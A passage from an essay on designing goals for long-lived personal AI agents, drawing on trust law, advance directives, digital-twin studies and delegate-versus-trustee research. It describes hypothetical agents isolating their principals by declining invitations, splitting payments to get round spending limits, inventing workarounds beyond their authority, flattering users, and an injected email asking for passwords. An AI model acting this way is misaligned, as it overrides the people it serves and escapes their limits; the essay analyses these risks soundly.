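Trusts can last even longer. In a trust, one person (the settlor) hands property to trustees, who manage it for others under fixed terms. Settlors often add a letter of wishes, which doesn't bind the trustees and is easy to replace when the settlor's views change. If the binding terms go out of date, a court can alter them. The Maine Legislature's *Modification or termination because of unanticipated circumstances* allows this when, because of events the settlor didn't anticipate, a change would further the trust's purposes. The change should follow what the settlor would probably have intended. California's version, *Probate Code section 15409* (Public.Law),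 even lets a court order trustees to do something the trust forbids.

*Trust Modification or Termination for Unanticipated Circumstances* (Newman, 2012) compares these powers with *cy pres*, a doctrine that lets a court direct a charity's money to a similar purpose if the original one becomes impossible. The Maine Legislature also allows this when the purpose has become unlawful, impracticable or wasteful.

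Under all these rules, trustees who think the terms have gone wrong must convince someone else before departing from them. An AI agent that could reinterpret its own goal whenever circumstances changed would have far more freedom than a trustee. But if nobody could change the goal, a principal who had lost capacity would be bound by whatever they wrote at 45.

### What happened to advance medical directives

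Millions of people have written *advance directives*, which state the medical treatments they would want or refuse if they became unable to decide. Researchers have studied whether people's wishes stay the same and whether the documents fit what eventually happens.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. This measure makes wishes look unstable because it counts even a single change and uses the highest figure when a study reported several. In the 15 better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing their wishes, while longer follow-up made no clear difference. This looks more like wishes going back and forth with mood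 and health than moving steadily in one direction, though 15 studies are too few to be sure.

A Dutch study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) sent a questionnaire every eighteen months to 5,726 people who already had directives. About 97% to 98% of those who had recently been through an event such as an illness, a bereavement or a birth reported that their preferences were unchanged or had become stronger.

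The two results are less contradictory than they seem. The Dutch participants belonged to a right-to-die association or a Christian patients' association, so most had probably thought about the subject more than other people. They also reported whether their views had changed, rather than stating their views again for comparison. In the spring 2007 survey, 1.2% of the right-to-die members with a recent life event reported a change in preferences, but 9.2% had altered their directive or written a new one. Some may only have been clarifying it. Still, people's reports that nothing has changed are weak evidence, and a personal agent will get the same kind of report if it asks, "Is this still what you want?"

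*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* is closer to the agent's instruction. Frail older people rated the importance of six aims of care up to three times in 24 weeks. Among those who answered every time, the rating for extending life was stable in only 61% (33 of 54 people), while each of the other five aims, including comfort and independence, was stable in at least 80%. The sample is small, but if these results are typical, the "alive" part of "alive and well" most needs checking in old age.

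Even when a person's wishes are stable, a document that doesn't fit the situation won't help carry them out. *Critical appraisal of advance directives given by patients with fatal acute stroke* (Alonso, Dörr and Szabo, 2017) examined the directives of 35 people who died on a German stroke unit. Only 16 directives described circumstances that matched what had happened. Most were meant for someone who was already dying, and doctors often couldn't tell at admission whether a stroke patient was dying. Nearly all the patients who hadn't used a notary had used a standard form. Only two directives had been updated, and the oldest was 15 years old.

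Readers can also disagree about whether a directive applies. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units* (Baumann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which clinicians treated half of the directives as applicable, while researchers who later reviewed the medical records thought 89% of the patients had met the conditions. In another study, hospital records contained only 93 of the 293 directives that patients reported having. An AI agent has an advantage over hospitals here, because software can keep the goal permanently available to it.

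Adding detail to a written goal doesn't clearly make it fit later situations better. According to a Council of Europe document cited in *Advance care planning and advance directives*, very precise directives leave doctors no room to adapt them, while very general ones may have nothing to do with the situation at hand. In *Anticipating need for intensive care in the healthcare trajectory of patients*, a kidney specialist complains that patients all ask to avoid unreasonable treatment, which nobody wants anyway. The goal "Keep this person alive and well" has the same defect, because it applies equally to almost anyone and so doesn't help the agent with the choices on which people differ.

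### Seven drafting devices

A principal can still write a much better goal than the six-word one. The four-attribute example shows how much some devices could help. As before, welfare is the sum of health, safety, friendship and independence, and the principal starts at 17.6. Each row shows where the agent ends up under a different goal. Apart from any floors, friendship and independence are assumed to share whatever health and safety don't use.

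| Goal | Health and safety, each | Friendship | Independence | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize health and safety | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same, with friendship at 4 or more | 6.48 | 4 | 0 | 17.0 |
| The same, with friendship and independence at 4 or more | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |
| Raise health and safety to 3, then stop | 3 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 18.8 |
| Raise health and safety to 5, then stop | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
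| Raise health and safety to 7, then stop | 7 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A *floor* sets a minimum for something the agent isn't trying to increase. It prevents the worst losses, and even rough floors for both friendship and independence recover most of the lost welfare. But the principal has to think of each good in advance, and the agent will reduce each one to its floor. Floors also need measurements, which can miss what the principal meant. For example, an agent with a minimum of two social occasions a week might count a video call with the dentist as one of them.

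With *satisfied-at-a-level targets*, the agent is supposed to stop once something is good enough. In the table, a target of 5 gives the best possible result even though it does not mention friendship or independence, provided the agent leaves the remaining time and money alone. A target two points too low reduces welfare by 1.2 points, while a target two points too high reduces it by 4, so it seems better to guess low. This approach still calls for caution because the models in *BioBlue* sometimes overshot targets stated clearly in their instructions.

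*Ranked priorities* specify which aim the agent should favor when two conflict. Without a ranking, the agent settles conflicts by its own habits, which may lean toward caution. But a strict ranking can be worse than none. If safety always comes before friendship, a tiny reduction in risk justifies cancelling any number of dinners with friends. The top priority should therefore be narrow, such as responding to an emergency that could kill the principal within hours.

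A *forbidden action* is easier to check than a target. "Never decline an invitation without asking" would have prevented most of the isolation in the earlier examples, and the principal can tell from the records whether the agent obeyed. But a ban can do harm in situations nobody expected, and California lets a court override the terms of a trust for the same reason. An agent can also obey the ban and still isolate the principal, for example by mentioning the flu every time it relays an invitation.

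*Spending and scope limits* cap the damage from a mistake. One sample instruction in *Make and register your lasting power of attorney* requires attorneys to consult a financial adviser before investing more than £10,000. At 3% inflation, £10,000 in thirty years would buy about as much as £4,100 does today, so under a fixed limit the agent has to ask about more and more decisions. An agent may also get around a limit on each payment by splitting a large one. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, points out that an agent with a legitimate goal can invent workarounds that exceed the authority it received for the original task. Soto proposes that the surrounding software require new permission whenever the task changes materially, because the agent's drive to finish should not determine what it may do.

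An *expiry date* stops a goal from outliving the person who meant it. Nobody has to notice that the text is out of date, which is useful given that only two of 35 stroke patients had updated theirs. But the goal may expire when the principal is too ill to renew it and needs the agent most. The text therefore has to state what the agent does after expiry. (Scheduled reviews raise further questions about how to ask.)

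Finally, a *named successor* takes over the principal's role when the principal can no longer give instructions. Small errors in wording matter here. Under the British rules, if someone appoints two brothers and a sister to act jointly, with a daughter as replacement, and one sibling dies, the other two lose all authority and the daughter decides alone. The model needs a successor too. Whitton advises leaving human successors a separate explanation of what they may do. An explanation for a new model could also record which of the old model's habits the principal asked for and which it developed without being asked.

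### A longer goal

With these devices, "keep this person alive and well" might become:

1. Do what this person has asked. If they haven't covered a situation, go by what they have said and done in similar ones. Rely on your own view of what is good for them only if that gives no answer, and consider the people they love.
2. Bring their health and safety up to the level their doctor considers adequate for their age, then stop.
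3. Make sure they can see friends or family in person at least twice a week.
4. If these aims conflict, deal first with any emergency that could kill them within hours. After that, their own current decisions come first, then company, then health and safety.
5. You must not decline an invitation without asking them, hide information from them, block anyone from contacting them or move them out of their home.
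6. You may spend up to £500 a month without asking, rising with inflation. You must not invest, borrow or change their will.
7. They would prefer a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital. Treat this as a preference and check it whenever they are well enough to answer.
8. These terms expire after five years unless they renew them. After that, only pay bills, renew prescriptions and call for help in an emergency.
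9. If two doctors agree that they can no longer decide for themselves, take instructions from their sister, or from their oldest friend if she can't act. Either may renew these terms. Give any model that replaces you this text and a list of the habits this person asked for.

An agent that followed this text would not have become any of the overprotective characters in *LifeKeeper Diaries*. It would accept the flu-season wedding if the principal wanted to go, and at some point it would stop trying to improve their sleep. It could still go wrong in at least two ways.

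In one case, the agent handles tasks like booking trains, reading bank statements and dealing with the plumber so well that the principal stops doing anything for themselves. By 68 the principal has good health and plenty of friends, but couldn't manage a week without the agent and no longer feels in charge of their own life. The agent has kept every term of the goal, because the goal set no floor for independence. This is the second row of the table, where welfare ends slightly below its starting level. The missing floor is easy to add once somebody notices, but by then the principal may have lost twenty years of practice.

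In the other case, the principal is 79 and their memory is getting worse, though no doctor has tested it. A charming man starts visiting twice a week and says he needs £400 a month for his roof. The agent tells the principal it suspects fraud, but the principal tells it to pay. The agent must pay, because the principal's current decision comes before its opinion and the sum is within the monthly limit. It also must not block the man's visits, which may count as company. The sister can't step in, because no doctors have agreed that the principal is unable to decide.

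More careful wording would not easily fix this. The terms that protect a competent principal from an overprotective agent also protect the man with the roof. If the sister could take over on weaker evidence, a competent principal could lose control of their money after two bad weeks.

### Delegate or trustee

The agent in the second case needs to know how far it may rely on its own judgment. Political theorists ask the same question about elected representatives. A *delegate* votes as the constituents would, while a *trustee* votes for what the trustee thinks is best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in a speech to the electors of Bristol in 1774. He argued that a representative betrays his constituents if he sacrifices his judgment to their opinion.

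*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the delegate and trustee roles in language models. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on behalf of each person. Some of the policies were contested, such as increasing immigration or the minimum wage, while others were ones experts largely agree on, such as vaccination and fluoride in drinking water.

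As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100, for each of the next six five-year periods. Fulay and colleagues then added up the scores for each option:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ is the score for years 25 to 30. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. If α is 1, all thirty years count equally. If α is 0.5, the last five years count 1/32 as much as the first five. In a simpler version, the model gave each option one short-term score and one long-term score.

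Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own position, with no voter in mind. The table shows how often votes on contested policies matched that position when the trustee gave heavy weight to the long term.

| Votes on contested policies | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
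| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

When the models judged what was good for people, their answers moved toward the models' own positions. The shift was largest for Republicans, whose predicted votes differed most from those positions. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

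On policies where experts agree, trustees mostly moved toward the expert view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, partly because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food depended on the wording. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustees make better decisions on settled questions but more biased ones on disputed questions.

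The evidence for the benefit in that trade-off is weak. On every policy with an expert consensus, the models' own positions already agreed with the experts, so a model that ignored the voter and voted by its own position would have produced the same improvement. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or the trustees served their interests.

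The result suggests that a principal with conventional views would hardly notice whether their personal agent was a delegate or a trustee, while one who keeps bees at 85 and refuses statins would notice a great deal. There will also be no expert consensus on most of the agent's decisions. Doctors may agree that a statin would lower the risk of a heart attack, but no expert can tell the principal how much that matters compared with not wanting to take pills.

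In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude may voice concerns about a decision but should respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives. It may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for them. That standard could help with the principal who can no longer manage a week alone, if the model applied it early enough.

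OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The October 2025 version tells models to support users' connections to other people, and not to flatter users or encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Both companies' guidelines mix the two roles and give the delegate role more weight when a decision mainly affects the user. An agent following either would probably warn the principal about the man with the roof more than once. If the principal still insisted on paying him, what the agent did next would depend largely on the model's judgment.

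## Learning the goal from personal data

The nine-term goal still left out the principal's independence, and a model's general idea of a good life won't fill such gaps for an 85-year-old who keeps bees and refuses statins. The agent could instead use data about this person to learn what they want. *Value calibration* means adjusting the agent's model of the principal's values to fit the data, and its confidence to match how often it is right. *Personal-Values Alignment Tech* (Sosebee, 2026) quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who imagines everyone having a tireless digital representative and calls aligning it with its user "the hardest part".

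### From data to a model of one person

The principal gives the agent some of the data directly, through interviews, questionnaires and corrections ("no, I'd have gone to that"). The rest comes from records they leave anyway, such as messages, purchases, readings from a watch and thousands of past choices. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) recommends using both kinds. People can deceive the agent or lack insight into themselves, and measurements miss things and need interpreting.

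Gwern thinks a person's data trail is less useful than it looks, because everyday life is so predictable. Ten years of grocery orders show what someone likes for breakfast, but not whether they would accept a feeding tube. A few strange hypothetical questions may help more. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern guesses that the main differences between people in personality and moral values amount to perhaps kilobits of information. A thousand yes-or-no answers can carry at most a kilobit, so a principal would not need to write millions of words if the agent asked the right questions.

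There are four main ways to use the data:

- *A profile in the prompt.* The agent reads a short description of the principal before it acts. The principal can read it too and correct it.
- *Stored memory.* The agent looks up old conversations and decisions when they seem relevant. This holds far more than a profile.
- *Fine-tuning.* Developers continue the model's training on the principal's data, which changes the model itself. Compaction can't remove what it has learned this way, but the principal can't easily inspect it or delete a mistake.
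- *Inferring a reward function.* The agent works backwards from the principal's behaviour to the wants that would best explain it. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning.

Sosebee groups such methods into two kinds, supplying context and training, and an agent can combine them.

The resulting model, often called a *digital twin*, can predict how the principal would answer or choose. A useful prediction includes a confidence level, such as an 80% chance that the principal would turn down an invitation. The agent is well calibrated if the principal would turn down about 80 of every 100 invitations given that estimate. The confidence level can determine whether the agent asks the principal before acting.

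### Why behaviour alone does not identify values

A principal keeps skipping medical check-ups. They may not care much about check-ups, be afraid of bad news, or be short of money. For each explanation, the table lists made-up numbers for the value of a check-up to the principal and the burden of going, which includes dread and lost money.

| Explanation | Worth of a check-up | Cost of going | Net | What would help |
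|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 1 | 2 | −1 | Leaving them alone |
| Fear | 10 | 11, mostly dread | −1 | A gentler doctor, or company in the waiting room |
| Lack of money | 10 | 11, mostly the fee | −1 | Help with paying |

Methods that infer a reward function usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. For a choice between going and staying at home, a standard formula is

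P(go) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔR))

where ΔR is the net value of going and β is how reliably the person does what is best for them. With ΔR at −1 and β at 1, the principal goes to 27% of their check-ups under all three explanations. No number of further check-ups would tell the explanations apart, because the behaviour depends only on the net value.

The formula also cannot distinguish a person who strongly dislikes check-ups but chooses erratically from one who mildly dislikes them and chooses with more care. If ΔR is −2 and β is 0.5, the product is still −1, so the probability is still 27%.

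If the principal starts going as soon as an insurer covers the fee, money was probably the reason they hadn't gone before. But the principal's choices can't show whether fear is an obstacle the agent should help with or a reason it should respect, so somebody still has to decide that.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make the same complaint about preferences in general. A record of choices mixes values with impulse purchases, fads, social pressure and addiction. Someone who puts their career before their relationships leaves the same record whether they are ambitious or under pressure. Economists have tried to clean up the data, for example by excluding choices influenced by addiction. Edelman and colleagues count these attempts as advances, but point out that each one relies on an outside judgment about which choices to exclude.

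### How accurate digital twins are

Researchers usually score a digital twin against the person's own consistency. They ask people the same questions twice, typically two weeks apart, and count how often the answers agree. They then divide the twin's accuracy by this figure. A twin that matches 70% of someone's answers is doing fairly well if the person matches only 80% of their own.

A twin can, however, predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, depending on their mood. Two of their answers agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a twin that always predicts "yes" is right 90% of the time. A twin could therefore score above 100% without knowing the person better than they know themselves.

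#### The interview study

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for around two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person would. They reported that the model predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a later version of the study gave 83% for the interviews, against 74% for a model that had only demographic facts such as age and sex, so much of the accuracy came from knowing a person's demographics.

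A new version from November 2026 uses Claude Opus 5.5 and shows a larger benefit from personal data.

| What the model had | Survey answers it matched |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other surveys | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks earlier | 79.5% |

Using the interview and surveys together closes about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from demographic facts and the person's own consistency. An open model fine-tuned on similar material did slightly better, at 75.2%, though its training included other participants' answers to the target questions. Long interviews may not be necessary, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

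The same data did not help predict people's choices in five economic games with real payments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, compared with 0.28 for guessing the group average for everybody. The simulations' choices were also closer to those that maximize earnings than the real people's choices were. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves but not how they act when something is at stake. A personal agent has to model both correctly, and many of its decisions involve the principal's money.

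#### New questions for the same people

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. Digital twins predicted answers to held-back questions from the same surveys with 71.7% accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) puts this at about 88% of the people's own consistency.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, on subjects such as privacy, fairness and sharing news. The twins answered the same questions. Accuracy is one minus the twin's error as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Random answers score fairly well too, so the table also gives the correlation, which measures how well the twins tracked differences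 between people.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding two and a half hours of questions to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy. It did raise the correlation to 0.20, but that is still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

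The two studies can be partly reconciled. Park and colleagues used a newer model, and in their latest version they repeated some of Peng and colleagues' checks. With only demographic facts, the simulations matched a generic respondent better than the actual person (75% against 61%). With the interview and surveys, they matched the person better (73% against 64%). The kind of question also seems to matter. Survey answers predict other survey answers well, but the new studies put people in situations they had not been asked about before, as the economic games did. The weaker results are probably more relevant to a personal agent, because such an agent rarely needs to predict a survey answer and in thirty years will face many situations that nobody thought to ask about at the start.

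#### Patients' wishes, and their relatives' guesses

When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Relatives are often wrong, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, and many find the task very stressful. Research cited in *I Wish I Knew* suggests that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand makes relatives less likely to say they don't know, but doesn't clearly make them more accurate.

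*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models that predicted whether 1,811 people in Switzerland would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic data, one used data likely to be in medical records, and one added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%, which equals or exceeds typical estimates for relatives. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* gives a much lower estimate for relatives, no better than chance.

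What an accuracy of 70.6% on a yes-or-no question means depends on how common each answer is. If 65% of people want resuscitation, a program that always answers "yes" is right 65% of the time. And if a model with only demographic data can predict someone's choices better than their spouse can, outperforming relatives doesn't show that a model has learned the individual's preferences.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposes a more personal version, a language model that learns from the patient's own writing and records. According to the paper, nobody can fully check such a model on the patients who need it, because they can't say what they would have wanted. Researchers can only compare its predictions with what people said about imaginary situations while they were well, and people don't always choose what they said they would.

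#### Two weeks and thirty years

The retests in these studies all took place within a short time, which is sensible for measuring noise but reveals very little about lasting change. Suppose 1% of a person's answers change permanently each year. Over two weeks, about 0.04% would change, far too little for any retest to detect. Over thirty years, about 26% would change. A twin built when someone is 45 could therefore have an excellent score and still be a poor model of that person at 75.

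In the Dutch survey of values, most of the mismatch between people's earlier and later answers appeared within the first few years. This is encouraging for long-term prediction, but nobody has tested a digital twin of someone over twelve years.

### The case for imitating one person

*Guardian Angels* is probably the most ambitious case for learning a goal from personal data. Gwern wants to replace the general-purpose assistant with a model that imitates one person's personality, values and preferences, then does what that person would do, but better and far more of it. The proposal has four parts.

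The agent first trains on everything available about the person it acts for, such as emails, chat logs and past sessions. This gives it a kind of common sense about that person. For example, if an email contains a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords abroad, a general assistant may follow it because some user somewhere might want that, but an agent that imitates one particular gardener in Leeds has no reason to follow it.

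The agent also keeps learning through dynamic evaluation, a technique in which the model continues training on new text as it arrives. Every correction changes the model itself, so time spent correcting the agent is no longer wasted. The training mixes in a little old data so that the model keeps its older skills.

The agent asks when it is unsure. Gwern suggests running several separately trained copies and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The agent would ask many questions early on, and eventually only a few hard ones a day. Gwern thinks this could get an agent to more than 99% autonomy. At three errands a day, asking about 1% of them would mean about 330 questions in thirty years, or roughly one a month.

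Finally, Gwern's standard for drift is lenient, because drift only has to stay slow within one lifetime and the principal can answer questions during that time.

Theory supports the third part. When an agent only imitates old records, one mistake can put it in a situation the principal was never in, where it is likely to make another. If it errs on a fraction ε of familiar steps, its total errors over T steps can grow in proportion to εT². In a method called DAgger, the principal instead says what they would have done in the situations the agent gets into, and the agent trains on those answers. In favourable conditions, errors then grow only in proportion to εT. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, imitation alone could lead to about 10 errors, compared with about 0.1 under DAgger.

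Imitation also largely avoids the problem in the four-attribute example. An imitator books check-ups about as often as its principal would have and calls the same friends, rather than trying to raise a health score for twenty years.

But the theory assumes that the teacher's answers don't depend on what the learner has been doing. A principal who has lived with the agent for twenty years will answer differently than they did at the start, partly because of the agent. Gwern's aim also goes somewhat beyond pure imitation. It is to make people a hundred times as productive, and someone that productive will soon face decisions they have never made before.

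Gwern has founded a company to build these agents and was working on a first prototype in summer 2026, so the idea has not yet had a real test. Gwern advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, though those prices are falling quickly.

### How more data can make things worse

#### Freezing an old self

An agent has to decide how much old data should count. Suppose a principal wants one thing from age 45 to 65 and then changes their mind completely. If the agent weights every year equally, its estimate will be only halfway to the new wish when the principal is 85.

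The agent could instead give old data less weight. If the weight of each record halves every two years, then two years after a lasting change in what the principal wants, the estimate will have moved halfway to the new values. But a six-month depression would also move it 16% of the way toward what the principal wanted while depressed. No single rate is right for both cases, since the agent can't tell from the numbers whether a new pattern is lasting or temporary.

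#### Treating habits as values

An agent that faithfully imitates its principal will copy their bad habits, such as ordering a takeaway most nights or swearing at cyclists. Many people would like an agent that helps them do better, and Gwern agrees that a good one should help its principal develop their ideals. But a person's data contains far more habits than ideals. If someone decides in one message to be a better brother and then forgets to ring for another eight months, an agent that learns by prediction will give more weight to the eight months than to the message.

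#### Overconfidence on new questions

Having an agent ask when it is unsure only works if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, an agent might act alone whenever it is at least 90% confident. If it is right 92% of the time on familiar questions, the rule works well there. But if it is just as confident on unfamiliar questions and right only 65% of the time, it will get about a third of them wrong without asking about any.

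Larger language models tend to be better calibrated, as Gwern notes. However, the results on digital twins suggest that a twin facing a new kind of question may answer like a typical member of the person's demographic group while still sounding like the person, which would make the error hard to spot. Decisions about a first serious illness, a bereavement or a move into care are new when they arrive, and a confident mistake about them would do the most harm.

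#### Flattery

An agent that knows what its principal wants to hear can easily say it. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) describes a test for this in medical advice. The user was either the patient or the patient's adult child, and each case had a recommended action and an inferior alternative. In different versions of a case, the user expressed no preference, asked for the recommended action, or asked for the inferior alternative. Some users also expressed fear or guilt, or appealed to beliefs about what responsible care involves. Comparing the versions can show whether a model's advice depends on what the user hopes to hear.

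The users stated these preferences in the conversation, so the test doesn't directly measure flattery caused by a stored profile. But a profile would supply the same kind of information in every conversation, even when the principal doesn't mention it. For example, an agent with a profile that includes the note "hates hospitals" may start finding reasons for the principal to delay having a mole checked.

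The agent needs to separate what the principal wants to hear from what they want to happen. Someone who hates hospitals may want to hear that they don't need to go to one, but also want to live to see their granddaughter grow up. Data about which replies the principal liked will mostly capture what they want to hear. Using this data would also mean counting a reply as a success years before anyone knew whether it was good advice.

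### A feedback loop in three rounds

Once an agent starts making decisions, its choices become part of the data it learns from. A small made-up example shows how quickly this can go wrong.

A principal receives 100 invitations a year and would accept 64 if they heard about them all. The agent starts with the correct estimate of 64. To save the principal time, it forwards the 64 invitations that look most promising and declines the rest. It misjudges some, so the principal accepts 48 of the 64 and never hears about another 16 they would have accepted.

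At the end of the year, the agent learns from the calendar, which shows that the principal went out 48 times. The agent doesn't distinguish the invitations the principal refused from the ones it declined for them, so the next year it forwards 48 invitations to them.

Suppose the principal always accepts three-quarters of the invitations they hear about. Suppose also that they get used to what they do, so each year the number they would accept moves a quarter of the way toward the number they did accept.

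| Round | Invitations passed on | Invitations accepted | Error in the agent's forecast | Invitations the principal would now accept, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 48 | 16 | 60 |
| 2 | 48 | 36 | 12 | 54 |
| 3 | 36 | 27 | 9 | 47 |

After three rounds, the principal goes out 27 times a year instead of 64, and the error in the agent's forecasts has fallen from 16 to 9. Anyone who judged the agent by the accuracy of its forecasts would conclude that it was getting to know the principal.

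The principal has lost 37 evenings out. They would still accept 20 of those if they heard about them, so a good interview could bring those back. The other 17 no longer appeal to them, and even if they answer honestly, asking what they want won't reveal that those evenings once did. If the loop continued, the principal would go out about four times in the tenth year.

The error in the data is easy to correct if someone notices it early. In the first year, the agent could also show the principal 9 of the 36 invitations it meant to decline, picked at random. On average, the principal would accept 4 of them. The agent could then estimate that the principal would have liked four-ninths of the 36, or 16, and add these to the 48 to get the right total of 64. Because nine invitations is a small sample, the estimate would vary from year to year, but it wouldn't keep falling.

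The rate at which the principal adapts is invented. If people don't adapt at all, a good interview can recover all the lost evenings. Lang gives a reason to expect some adaptation in what he calls the interference problem. People tend to give machines too much authority, possibly even about their own values. If an agent tells someone they have always been a private person, they may believe it and start declining invitations themselves, which makes the claim true. Lang thinks the risk is highest for people who are isolated, impressionable or constantly consulting the agent. He also notes that advertisers, friends and family influence people all the time, and that an agent's influence at least starts from the person's own values. That is a fair reply for the first round of the loop, but by the third, the agent is working in good part from its own earlier decisions.

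### Asking for reasons and ideals

A record of choices leaves out the reasons for them. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who puts health first in order to be present for their children. An ordinary list of preferences would show only that health comes first.

Knowing the reason for a preference could be very useful to a long-lived agent. For example, a 45-year-old might want every year of life that medicine can provide because their children are small. If the agent records that reason, it has grounds to raise the matter again when the children are 35 and have children of their own. If it records only the preference, it would have no cue to ask until the principal brought it up, perhaps when already in the hospital.

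Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, structured descriptions that distinguish lasting values from fads, pressure and addiction, and record how one value supports another. They argue that free text, which AI companies use in their guidelines, isn't enough because it doesn't settle what counts as a value or how to apply one in a new case. In one example, an assistant asks a user about health and finds that they mean "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life. The phrase "alive and well" has a similar problem. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working systems.

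The interview method also can't be neutral about values. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to ask about the right conflicts, such as telling the truth when it would be unkind, and choosing those conflicts requires a theory of what integrity is. Edelman and colleagues accept this, and argue that preference-based methods also depend on such theories but leave them unstated.

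A team at the National University of Singapore's medical school is building the *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* for medical decisions. It takes people through scenarios to learn how much they care about longevity, comfort, independence and being a burden on others, and how these priorities shift with the situation. This seems better than using fixed ratings, because someone may put longevity first when the treatment is a pill and last when it is a ventilator.

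#### Two models and an argument

Lang proposes giving an agent two models of its principal, one of the person as they are and one of the person they hope to become. The agent's advice should help close the gap between them. Both models can be revised, which leads to what he calls the *Anchoring Problem*. An agent that "drops anchor" keeps its principal's original values and may miss a real change, while one that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever the principal says today and may go along with every lapse.

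A principal might tell the agent at 55 that they want to become someone who says yes to people, then at 58 turn down a fourth dinner in a row and say they don't recognize that description of themselves. Lang sees three possible explanations. The model may have been wrong all along, which is likely if they say "I never wanted that". They may have changed, which "I don't want that any more" would suggest. Or they may still want it but find it hard, and prefer to drop the ideal rather than admit to falling short.

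To tell a lapse from a real change in values, Lang's agent talks to the principal. It might ask what they felt when the invitation came, or whether they have found something this hard before and been glad they did it. Guilt suggests a lapse, and a feeling of distance from the old ideal suggests a real change. A small change with an obvious cause needs little explanation, while a large, sudden one with no obvious cause needs more. The principal has to defend the claim that the value is new, but not the value itself. If the conversation doesn't settle the question, the agent leaves its models unchanged and waits.

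This is a sensible way to treat an articulate 58-year-old with time to talk, but less clearly so for a tired 79-year-old who is losing their memory and would have to persuade their own software that they have changed. Waiting when in doubt also favours the earlier self, and the doubt will be greatest for people who find it hardest to explain themselves. Lang leaves to future work the design for people with little insight or little capacity for long discussion. Guilt is also not very reliable evidence here, because being questioned about a dinner invitation could produce it.

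### Objections to personalized moral models

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz, whom Lang quotes, objects that a personalized model "seeks to predict what the agent [the person] must decide." For some choices, the data doesn't yet contain an answer. For example, a person becomes someone who cares for their father at home partly by deciding to do it, and a forecast would treat that decision as an existing fact about them.

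Lang replies that the objection applies only to a system that dictates the answer, not to one that helps the person think. But a personal agent acts as well as advises, and it has to do something about the father's care when the principal doesn't reply for a week.

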